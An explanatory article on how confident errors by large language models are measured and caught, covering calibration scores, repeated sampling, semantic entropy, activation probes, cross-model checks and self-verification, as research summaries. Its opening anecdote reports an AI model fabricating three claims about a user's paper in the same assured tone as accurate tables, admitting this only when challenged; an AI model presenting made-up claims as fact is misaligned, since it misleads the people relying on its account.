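# Catching confident AI mistakes: external verifiers and training models to recognise their own errors

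## What a confident mistake is and how it is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer questions by generating text one fragment at a time. Their wrong answers are often as fluent as their right ones and give no hint that the reader should check them. A *confident error* is a wrong answer that a model gives with high confidence or without any warning. The popular word "hallucination" largely overlaps in meaning, but people use it loosely, for anything from an invented court case to a slip in logic.

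Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, documents a small example from 3 September 2026. He was writing a paper about how well AI agents find facts in folders of documents, with help from Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. In several replies the model accurately reproduced tables from his result files, but it also made three baseless claims about the paper. It misdescribed the purpose of one of his scripts, said the study had no test of long chains of look-ups when it did, and built a mock hostile review on a study design it had not checked. Its tone was the same for the true and false material. Sánchez noticed that the account of his own design did not make sense and went back to the source documents. Only then did the model concede that the tables were real but that it had fabricated the other claims.

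One exchange can't show how common these errors are, but it does show why they are hard to catch. Accurate numbers surrounded the false claims, and the person who spotted the errors already knew the right answer.

### Where a confidence number can come from

Given the text so far, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer ends. Suppose someone asks for the year of a treaty, and the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "1912", 0.3 to "1913" and the rest to other years. The reader sees 1912 six times in ten and 1913 three times in ten, in the same plain sentence each time, without the probability.

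*Confidence* here means a number between 0 and 1 for how likely an answer is to be right. The easiest way to get one is to add a line to the prompt asking for a percentage. This works on any chatbot, including those whose internals the company keeps private. But the percentage is generated text, and it may reflect the phrasing of the prompt as much as the state of the network. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small chat models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), output near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether their answers are right or wrong.

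Someone with access to the token probabilities can use those instead, for instance by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in the answer or by measuring how widely the network spread its probability over the alternatives. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, that spread separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better than the stated percentage does. However, token probabilities apply to a particular wording, so "1912" and "in 1912" split the probability of the same answer between them.

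Repeated sampling avoids the wording problem. An evaluator asks the model the same question ten times and groups the replies by meaning. If eight of them give 1912, the evaluator takes 0.8 as the confidence. This measures *output consistency*, how strongly a model's answers to one question concentrate on a single answer. It takes ten times as much compute as asking once, and it assigns a confidence of 1.0 to a wrong answer that the model repeats every time.

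Finally, researchers can look for signs that an answer is right in the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to each token. They collect activations for many answers, label each answer right or wrong, and train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to predict the label from the activations. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that activations carry well-calibrated information about accuracy along one direction, while the confidence that the model puts into words lies along another, almost at right angles to it (the cosine similarity was below 0.04, where 0 means a right angle and 1 the same direction). If that holds up, a model can contain a decent estimate of its own accuracy even when it states too much confidence in its answer.

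### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence number can be good in two ways. *Calibration* is how closely confidence matches the share of right answers. A well-calibrated model should be right on about 70% of the questions where it reports 70% confidence (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*). *Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. An example with ten invented answers shows the difference.

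| Confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \text{confidence}_b - \text{share right}_b \rvert$$

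For the ten answers, that is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.18. Some benchmarks square the gaps before averaging and then take the square root, which gives 0.20 here. Both results depend on how the answers are divided into bins. The average confidence is 0.7 and seven of the ten answers are right, so putting them all in one bin would give an error of zero.

The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence $p$ and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. The four right answers at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each, the three at 0.7 contribute 0.09 each, the two wrong ones at 0.2 contribute 0.04 each, and the single wrong answer at 0.9 contributes 0.81. The total is 1.20, so the score is 0.12, and one confident error accounts for about two thirds of it. The Brier score is also a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that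 on average it is best when the stated probability is the true one. If an answer has a true chance $q$ of being right, the expected score works out at

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is smallest at $p = q$. Shading the number up or down can only hurt.

The usual measure of discrimination is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Seven right and three wrong answers make 21 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 14 pairs, equal confidence in 4 and lower confidence in 3, so AUROC is (14 + 2)/21, or 0.76. Confidence assigned at random would score 0.5 on average, and perfect separation would score 1.

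A model that attaches 0.7 to every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of exactly 0. Its AUROC is 0.5, since every pair is a tie, and its Brier score is 0.21, worse than the 0.12 above. Its scores don't help identify which answers are wrong. The badly calibrated model in the table is far more useful, because rechecking its answers below 0.5 catches two of the three errors without spending effort on right answers. The error this misses is the wrong answer at 0.9.

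GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, came close to the constant case in a test by Sánchez, who put 41 financial look-up questions to six models, three times each. When he supplied only the documents that held the answers, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a confidence of 90 or more to all 123 of its answers. Its average confidence was 98.5, and his grader marked 82.9% of the answers right. The grader failed some correct answers because of their format, so the real gap may be smaller. Reading "98" as "83" would repair most of the calibration, but it would not show which answers were wrong.

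### What a check buys

A *verifier* is anything that accepts or rejects a proposed answer. It might be a program that runs tests, a person with the documents, a second model, or just a rule that throws out answers below some confidence. Three numbers determine what it achieves. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy, $s$ the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts, known as the *false acceptance rate*. The accepted answers are then right at the rate

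$$\frac{a\,s}{a\,s + (1-a)\,f}.$$

If $a = 0.8$, $s = 0.95$ and $f = 0.2$, then 800 of 1,000 answers are right. The verifier accepts 760 of these and 40 of the 200 wrong answers, so 95% of the answers it accepts are right, up from 80% of all answers. It also rejects 40 right answers.

The formula is easier to use in terms of odds. Before the check, the odds of a right answer are 4 to 1. The check multiplies them by $s/f$, here 4.75, which makes them 19 to 1. If a model reports 0.7 for every answer, any threshold accepts all the answers or none, so the odds don't change. The result also depends heavily on how accurate the model is before the check. If the model is right only half the time, the same check leaves about 83% of accepted answers right, so more than one in six is wrong.

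### How overconfident current models are

The most visible calibration figures come from Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very hard questions written by experts. Scale prompts each model for an answer and a confidence, and reports the squared-gap version of calibration error in percentage points. When the exam first appeared in early 2025, every model scored below 10% with a calibration error above 80. The encyclopaedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces Scale's figures as of 1 May 2026. The last column below adds each model's accuracy and calibration error. This type of error is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so the sum is an upper limit on the model's average stated confidence.

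| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Ceiling on average confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 | 97 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 | 82 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6 | 50 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 | 83 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 91 |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3 | 79 | 87 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 4.5 | 77 | 82 |
| Nova Pro | 4.4 | 80 | 84 |

Calibration error falls from nearly 80 in the bottom three rows of the table to between 38 and 51 in the top four, but this may reflect higher accuracy rather than better self-knowledge. The ceiling on average confidence, shown in the last column, hardly changes, so the stronger models may be stating much the same confidence as the weak ones and being right more often. A few entries break the pattern. In Scale's table for November 2026, the second-ranked model was right on 46.5% of questions with an error of 20, so its confidence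 cannot have averaged more than about 67%. The leader, at 54.8% with an error of 39, could have averaged as much as 94%.

These numbers probably overstate the problem in ordinary use. Scale only considered questions that several leading models had already failed to answer correctly, and almost any model will look overconfident on questions chosen because models get them wrong.

The same model can be well calibrated on one set of questions and very badly calibrated on another. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some tested physical reasoning or arithmetic, some asked for a particular word in a famous book, and some asked about facts a model could not know, such as the colour of a certain Madrid kiosk on a certain day. Guessing among the four options and reporting 25% confidence earns a Brier score of 0.1875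 (lower is better). Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which had the ceiling of 97% in the table above, scored 0.103 here, level with Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. Five of the 15 models scored worse than guessing at 25% would have, and the worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest models in the test. Some models are therefore greatly overconfident, but this is not true of all models.

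Whether a model will decline to answer matters more to most users than the percentages it states. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) measures this with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. A right answer raises the score, a wrong one lowers it, and declining leaves it unchanged, so 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones. At the launch in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), the firm that runs the test, reported that leading models scored only slightly above 0. A year later the best score is 54, by Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which uses a revised set without the easiest questions.

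The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the percentage of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. The rest are partial answers or abstentions. As of November 2026 Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. The most accurate model was Claude Fable 5.1, which got 68% of questions right and had a net score of 46. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its scale implies, Fable 5.1 answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, or more than two thirds of those it failed to get right. By the same arithmetic Gemini 4 Carbon was right on about 59% and wrong on about 5%. Both are among the strongest models of late 2026, but ranking them by accuracy alone would favour Fable 5.1, which on these estimates gave over four times as many wrong answers. Most tests rank models by accuracy, which rewards guessing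 and gives no credit for abstaining.

Sánchez gave his six models no credit for declining to answer, and none declined. When he placed the relevant documents among irrelevant ones, 120 of the 167 wrong answers with a usable confidence figure (72%) had a confidence of 80 or higher. Checking only the answers below 80 would have missed all of these errors. The share depends on the grader, but it was still about half under a provisional rescoring that accepted more answer formats.

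People are overconfident too. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a 2025 Carnegie Mellon study in which Trent Cash, Danny Oppenheimer and colleagues gave human participants and four chatbots the same tasks: trivia, predictions of American football games and Academy Awards, and a Pictionary-style drawing game. Both groups overestimated beforehand how well they would do, and their success rates were fairly similar. Afterwards, people who had done worse than they expected lowered their estimates, though not quite far enough, while the chatbots did not lower theirs and if anything grew more confident. On average, Gemini predicted that it would identify 10.03 of 20 sketches in the drawing game, identified 0.93, and then estimated that it had identified 14.40.

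The researchers collected their data over two years, so the chatbots they tested are well behind those of late 2026, and Gemini's result was the most extreme. In *ConfidenceBench*, a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, while the two best models scored 0.103. One volunteer is weak evidence about people in general, but the best models no longer look worse than a careful person at assigning a probability to a multiple-choice answer. *ConfidenceBench* did not test whether models have become better at revising an estimate after doing badly.

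### Two remedies and the errors that escape both

Two remedies aim to reduce $f$, the share of wrong answers that get through in the acceptance formula. One is to check the model's answers with an external verifier, whose verdict does not rely on the answering model. This can be a test suite, a proof checker, a search through documents, another model or a person. The other is to train the model to recognise when it is likely to be wrong, so that it lowers its confidence in those answers or declines to give them. The two can be combined by using trustworthy confidence scores to choose which answers an expensive verifier should check.

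Both leave some wrong answers that the model gave confidently and the checker passed. These answers aren't flagged, so nobody can count them from the flags. Measuring $f$ requires a set of answers that someone has independently established as right or wrong, but people mostly ask a model questions when they don't know the answer. Sánchez caught his three false claims because he had designed the study they described. A reader without that knowledge would have seen a page of accurate tables and had no reason to doubt the sentences around them.

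## Errors a model repeats every time it is asked

Sometimes a person can catch a wrong answer without knowing the right one by asking again. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives an example in which an open-source model answered the same question three times with the dates "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", although the prompt requested an answer only if the model knew it. At most one of these could have been right, and none was. Repeated sampling turns asking again into a routine test. It works well on errors that change between attempts, but it misses errors that the model repeats.

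### Semantic entropy

The best-known version is *semantic entropy*, a measure of how widely a model's answers spread over different meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, start as other repeated-sampling methods do, with ten answers to the same question grouped by meaning. A second language model does the grouping, putting two answers together only if each implies the other in the context of the question. "Paris" and "It's Paris" pass this test as answers to a question about the capital of France. "In Lyon" and "in France" fail it as answers to a question about someone's birthplace, because Lyon implies France but France doesn't imply Lyon. The last step is to compute the entropy of the groups,

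$$\text{SE} = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. A fuller version weights each answer by its token probabilities, but Farquhar and colleagues found that simple counting works about as well.

Suppose a model is asked ten times for the year of a treaty and answers 1912 seven times, 1913 twice and 1921 once. The three years contribute 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23 to the entropy, which is therefore about 0.80 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Ten different years would give 2.30, the maximum for ten samples. Ten identical answers would give 0, whether or not they are correct.

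Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, using LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral models that are now long outdated. It separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.79. Entropy computed over exact wordings, without the grouping step, scored 0.69, as did a probe on the model's activations. The grouping can also go wrong. When the question was about the launch of a television service, "1998" and "1 October 1998" were put in separate groups, so the method flagged a correct answer as unreliable.

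The method targets what its developers call confabulations, wrong answers that depend on chance. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a neighbouring one. They wrote that the method does not help when a model is systematically wrong, for instance because it learned a common misconception. Karin Verspoor, a computer scientist outside the project, likewise said in Scientific American's *Can One Chatbot Catch Another's Lies?* that the paper "only covers one little corner of this space".

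### Fifteen samples, one wrong answer

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, separated the errors a model repeats from those that vary when it is asked again. They first collected each model's *greedy answer*, the one it produces by always choosing the most probable token instead of drawing at random. Whenever that answer was wrong, they drew fifteen more answers to the same question at a temperature of 0.5. They classed the mistake as a *self-consistent error* if all fifteen meant the same as the greedy answer, and as inconsistent otherwise.

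Whether an answer is labelled "self-consistent" depends partly on the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before the draw. At 0.5, the software squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.9 and its only rival has 0.1. Squaring and rescaling raise the 0.9 to 0.988, so fifteen draws all agree 83% of the time. At a temperature of 1, another common setting, the probabilities are unchanged and the draws would all agree only 21% of the time. The label therefore covers some answers that the same model would contradict about one time in ten at a temperature of 1.

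Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in nine models, five from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series (3 to 72 billion parameters) and four from Meta's Llama 3 series (1 to 70 billion). The questions came from two datasets, SciQ (science) and TriviaQA (trivia). Inconsistent errors fell sharply as model size increased, but self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly.

Suppose, for illustration, that on 1,000 questions a small model makes 300 errors that vary between samples and 60 that it repeats every time, while a large model makes 100 and 60. The large model makes fewer errors in total, 160 instead of 360, but the share that repeated sampling cannot flag is 38%, compared with 17% for the small model. Agreement among the large model's answers therefore rules out a smaller share of its possible errors.

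Part of the flat trend may come from faulty questions. If the reference answer is wrong or ambiguous, every model that consistently gives the true answer is marked as making a self-consistent error, and scaling does not remove it. Test sets do contain such questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports a question in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, that models consistently answered against the official key. A constant number of bad questions would produce the same trend as errors that resist scaling, so the finding would be stronger with a hand-checked answer key.

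### Four detectors on both kinds of error

To find out whether other methods catch what semantic entropy misses, Tan and colleagues built two test sets for each model and question set. One contained only self-consistent errors and the other only inconsistent ones. Both had the same number of wrong answers and the same number of right answers. They ran four types of detector on these sets. The first combined the token probabilities of the answer. The second, P(True), asked the model whether its answer was true and measured the probability of the word "True". The third was semantic entropy, and the fourth was a probe on the model's activations at the last token. They trained the probe either on the question set it was tested on or on the other one, to see whether it generalised. These are the AUROC values for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ.

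| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.91 | 0.73 |

Semantic entropy's failure to detect these errors follows almost directly from how they are defined. If every wrong answer in a test has an entropy of 0, a right answer can tie with it but cannot have lower entropy, so AUROC cannot exceed 0.5. Across four models and both question sets, AUROC ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. The few values above 0.5 mean that the detector's entropies did not match the definition perfectly. A verifier that accepts every answer with zero entropy would have a false acceptance rate of about 1 on these errors, so its approval would not help distinguish them from right answers.

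The probe's decline is more informative because the definition of self-consistent errors does not guarantee it. A probe does not use the repeated samples, yet the AUROC of probes trained on the matching question set fell by 0.06 to 0.14 in all eight comparisons. Activations may contain a decent estimate of accuracy overall, as *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap* reports, but that estimate is worse on self-consistent errors, which resemble knowledge more closely inside the network than occasional errors do.

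### Adding a second model's activations

If the answering model's own activations don't contain enough evidence, another model's might. Tan and colleagues tested this with a *cross-model probe*. They feed the question and the finished answer to a second model and record that model's activations as it processes the text. The second model does not write an answer of its own. A probe trained on its activations gives an error score $s_V$, the original model's probe gives $s_M$, and the final score is a weighted average:

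$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\,s_M + \lambda\,s_V.$$

They try values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and keep the one that works best on validation data. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, with Qwen2.5 14B as the second model, the AUROC on self-consistent errors rose from 0.79 to 0.87. In the other seven comparisons with matching training data, it rose by 0.01 to 0.08. When the probes were trained on one question set and tested on the other, the gains were between 0.05 and 0.10. These gains are useful, but in this setting the combined probe was still better on inconsistent errors, with an AUROC of 0.94.

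The second model may help because it is independent and makes different errors, or just because it has more knowledge. If independence is the reason, a small, cheap model from another company could check a frontier model. If the reason is knowledge, the checker has to be at least as strong as the model it checks, and the strongest model has no suitable checker.

Tan and colleagues varied the second model in one setting, self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5 7B on SciQ, where the model's own probe scored 0.825.

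| Second model | Same family as the answering model? | Second model's probe alone | Both probes combined | Chosen $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | yes | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | no | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | yes | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | no | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |

Moving from a 3-billion-parameter model to one of 70 billion or more added about 0.03 within either family, while changing family at roughly the same size added only about 0.01. With Qwen2.5 72B as the second model, the best weight on the original model's probe was zero, so all the evidence came from the larger model. On these figures, knowledge accounts for most of the gain.

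Independence still seems to help. Both 3-billion-parameter models had weaker probes than Qwen2.5 7B's own, yet adding either one improved the result, which can only happen if the probes' mistakes differ somewhat. Llama 3.2 3B did slightly better than the 0.840 reached in the main experiment by Qwen2.5 14B, a much larger model from the same family as the answering model. But differences of 0.01 from one model on one question set could easily be noise, and Tan and colleagues recommend using a second model that is both larger and from another family.

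The researchers turned to a second model because they had observed that self-consistent errors rarely overlap between models. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. The other 90.4% includes every question that Llama answered correctly. Llama has five times as many parameters and would know some of the answers that Qwen lacked, so the low overlap is not a reliable measure of independence.

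Ding avoided this complication by looking only at questions that both models got wrong. OpenAI's gpt-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 missed the same 15 of 46 GPQA questions, and on 10 of the 15 they chose the same wrong option. Chance would have produced a match on about 31% of the 15, after allowing for each model's preference for certain answer letters. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 the match was 10 out of 14. For Claude Opus 4.7 it was 6 out of 12, too few to rule out chance. The samples are tiny, and having only three wrong options per question makes matches more likely. Even so, models from different companies seem to share more of their confident errors than the 9.6% suggests, which also limits how much we can learn from disagreement between models.

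### Why a model would repeat a mistake

Tan and colleagues suggest two causes: misconceptions common in the training data, and biases from the supervised training that follows. They offer both as conjecture and call for controlled experiments.

The evidence that models share misconceptions consists of examples. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined a panel of four models from different families, whose unanimous answer was marked wrong on 6 of 198 GPQA problems. In two of the six, the models were right and the grader failed to recognise the form of the answer. The other four errors came from conventions that the models had in common. In one, all four models associated a spectral line of a certain energy with the well-known 21-centimetre hydrogen line, when the reference answer was the cold atomic gas between the stars. In another, they gave an energy per mole where the key gave the same quantity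 per gram, which is a difference in units more than a false belief about chemistry. These patterns are consistent with models learning the same habits from the same textbooks and websites. However, four cases are too few to show how common this is, and agreement between models is different from one model repeating its own error.

The evidence about tuning is better. A *base model* has only learned to predict text, and developers then tune it to follow instructions and give answers that people or automatic graders prefer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured the confidence of base and tuned models by sampling 50 answers to each question. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including some with fewer than a billion parameters. Many of the tuned models were poorly calibrated, typically because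 they were overconfident.

Their explanation starts from the training objective. Suppose a base model puts 70% of its probability on one answer across a class of questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Moving some probability to other answers would lower the prediction error, so training pushes the model in that direction. This works only if the network can represent how likely it is to give each answer before it starts writing. The full argument is partly proved and partly conjectured. Training on preferences or rewards lacks this pressure. It favours whichever answer scores best and may leave the alternatives with almost no probability. The clearest comparison used three versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral 7B. The base version and one trained on written examples were better calibrated than the third, which was tuned further on preferences between pairs of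 answers and was significantly miscalibrated.

If a base model is calibrated, the answers it gives every time must nearly always be right, so repeated errors should be rare before tuning. That would make tuning a larger cause than misconceptions, at least on trivia and school mathematics. This is an inference from two separate studies, though, and counting self-consistent errors in the same model before and after tuning would test it directly. The sampling temperature would also matter in that test, because Nakkiran and colleagues sampled at 1 and Tan and colleagues at 0.5. A perfectly calibrated model is wrong on one in ten of the answers it gives with probability 0.9, and at a temperature of 0.5 many of those errors would be counted as self-consistent.

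Other repeated errors come from the prompt. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) put 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam to 38 models, five times each. Adding a misleading passage cut accuracy from 62% to 49%, but the models' answers remained consistent from run to run. In multiple-choice tests, the order of the options can have a similar effect. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, the accuracy of gpt-4.1-mini fell from 50% to 29%, and its majority answer had the same content under every ordering on only 35% of the questions. In such cases the model is partly repeating a letter, and changing the wording or the order between samples can expose errors that identical prompts would hide.

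### Reasoning models

Tan and colleagues did not test *reasoning models*, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that this working makes a model's wrong answers vary less from sample to sample, even though each sample takes its own route to a conclusion. He used two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, in which the working can be turned on or off. This let him compare each model with itself, which removes differences in size and training data.

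For each problem he drew eight answers and computed the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers coincide. If $n$ answers are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer $a$, that chance is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

If six answers are wrong, with four giving one value and two giving another, then $C$ = (12 + 2)/30 = 0.47. If all six agree, $C$ = 1. Turning reasoning on raised the average $C$ in all ten comparisons (two models on five sets of questions), with a median increase of 0.13. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on competition mathematics and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA. The pattern held when Althoubi compared only problems on which both modes made at least two errors, so the increase can't be explained just by reasoning leaving the harder problems unsolved.

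Reasoning also made the models wrong much less often. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the eight answers were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. Reasoning therefore made agreement only slightly less useful as a warning sign. For the 8-billion-parameter model in competition mathematics, agreement's AUROC was 0.95 with reasoning off and 0.92 with it on, which is still strong. On the other four sets of questions, it fell from 0.87 to 0.81. With reasoning on, a user sees fewer errors, but the remaining ones are more likely to be repeated when the user asks again.

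Token probabilities are a poor substitute, because the model's reasoning often settles the answer before the model writes it. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026), a study of small models, found that samples that disagreed with the majority were as committed to their answers as those that agreed. In the 8-billion-parameter model Althoubi tested, a higher probability at the answer token predicted a right answer when reasoning was off but a *wrong* one when it was on. He also weighted the votes among the eight answers by confidence signals, but in 280 combinations of method, model and question set, no weighting was significantly better than a plain majority vote.

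Repeated answers within a single attempt are different, because the model may not have finished reasoning. To save compute, some systems interrupt a model as it reasons, ask for its current answer and stop once successive answers match. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) examined 134 cases in which a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model gave matching but wrong answers. Two annotators judged that the model had settled on a wrong value in only 24.6% of them, that it had not yet converged on an answer in 56.7%, and that the format of the interruption had caused the error in the rest. Letting the model finish might have corrected many of these errors, whereas a self-consistent error persists across fifteen complete attempts.

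Evidence on stronger models is thinner. Ding pooled 50-sample runs by 53 people on a graduate course, using gpt-4.1, which doesn't reason at length before answering. When at least 80% of its answers to a GPQA question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. In a smaller check with ten samples for each of 48 questions, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model, was wrong on 20% of the questions where it reached that level of agreement. These figures may reflect the set-up as much as the model, because Opus 4.7 got only 58% of the questions right overall, which is surprisingly low for a leading model of 2026, and Ding could not control the sampling temperature. Ding also used a looser threshold than Tan and colleagues, who required every sample to agree.

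*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) measures how often a model is wrong on medical exam questions when all its sampled answers agree. Qwen3 8B gave the same answer in all eight samples on 59% of the questions in MedQA, a standard set, and 13.4% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On MedXpertQA, a much harder set, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. For HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical reasoning model of the same size, only 6.2% of unanimous MedQA answers were wrong, but the two models differ in too many ways to attribute the improvement to reasoning.

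Wang and colleagues then looked for ways to tell the right unanimous answers from the wrong ones. Comparing the model's explanations, which might be more consistent when it knows the answer, barely helped, with an AUROC of 0.59 on MedQA. They also had the model write search queries for evidence *against* its answer, used the queries to retrieve medical documents, and asked the question eight more times with those documents in the prompt. Across three sets of questions, the majority answer changed in 14% to 27% of cases where the original answer was wrong and in 3% to 6% of cases where it was right. Telling the model to play devil's advocate without the documents changed none of the 746 unanimous MedQA answers, so the documents were responsible for the changes.

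Wang and colleagues combined the two tests into a rule for withholding answers. On MedQA questions where the model gave the same answer every time, the rule kept 55% of the answers, and 9.0% of those were wrong, compared with 13.4% before filtering. The rule's statistical guarantee was an error rate of at most 15%, which is higher than the unfiltered rate. With more calibration questions, they could guarantee at most 10%, but only by withholding nearly four in five of these answers.

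## What a model can detect in its own answers

Asking a model the same question again can't expose an error that it repeats, but an evaluator can instead show the model its finished answer and ask whether it is right. This is called *self-verification*. It isn't obvious why this should work, because the model has just preferred that answer to every alternative and would need a new reason to reject it. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) similarly asked why a model wouldn't give the correct answer first if it is able to correct itself.

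"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" studied *intrinsic self-correction*, in which a model revises its work without outside feedback. The model answered a question, wrote a critique of its answer, and then answered again with the critique in the prompt. On a sample of 200 school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. The wrong options in that set often look relevant, so a prompt to look for problems may have led the model to switch from one plausible option to another.

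Other researchers had reported gains from the same procedure. Huang and colleagues found that some had used the answer key to decide when to stop, so the model revised only wrong answers. Revising then can't lower the score, and even a random guess can raise it. With the key, GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% on the same common-sense questions. The model could produce better answers, but it couldn't identify which of its answers to replace.

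### First-order and second-order confidence

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) draws on theories of how people and animals judge their own decisions. On a *first-order* account, the signal that selects an answer also supplies the confidence in it. In a language model, that signal is the token probabilities. If a model answers 1912 because that year had the highest probability, and its confidence comes from the same probabilities, 1912 must still look like the best answer afterwards. On a *second-order* account, a partly separate process evaluates the completed answer and can disagree with the process that produced it.

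Someone trying to recall the capital of Australia may say Sydney, then recognise on hearing it that it is wrong. Recall has to get from the question to the fact, whereas recognition only has to judge whether a question and an answer belong together. Similarly, a language model has only the question to work from when it starts its answer, but any computation after the answer can use both. Because the same network produces the answer and judges it, the two processes can be only partly independent.

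A purely first-order system could detect some of its own errors, although Kumaran and colleagues argue that it could detect none. If the most probable year has a probability of only 0.2, it is probably wrong, and a system that could read its own probabilities could report this. But it couldn't conclude that another year was more likely. Stated confidence that contains information missing from the token probabilities would be better evidence of a second-order process, as would revisions that improve on the most probable answer.

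### Answer, verify and revise

Kumaran and colleagues looked for both in Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, using 7,227 questions from TriviaQA. In the first prompt, they asked for a short answer without reasoning, followed by a confidence level from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In the second, they showed the model its answer and asked whether it was correct, Y or N. In the third, they showed it the question, the answer and its verdict, and asked what it believed the correct answer was. The model always chose the most probable token, so random sampling could not explain a changed answer.

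Gemma's first answers were right 75.5% of the time. It confirmed 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. For every 1,000 questions, that is about 740 right answers and 167 wrong ones confirmed.

| First answer | Number | Model accepts | Model rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 755 | 740 | 15 |
| Wrong | 245 | 167 | 78 |

By the acceptance formula, about 82% of the accepted answers are right, compared with 75.5% of all answers. A rejection is more informative, since 78 of the 93 rejected answers are wrong. A user who rechecked only those 93 would save a lot of effort but miss two thirds of the errors.

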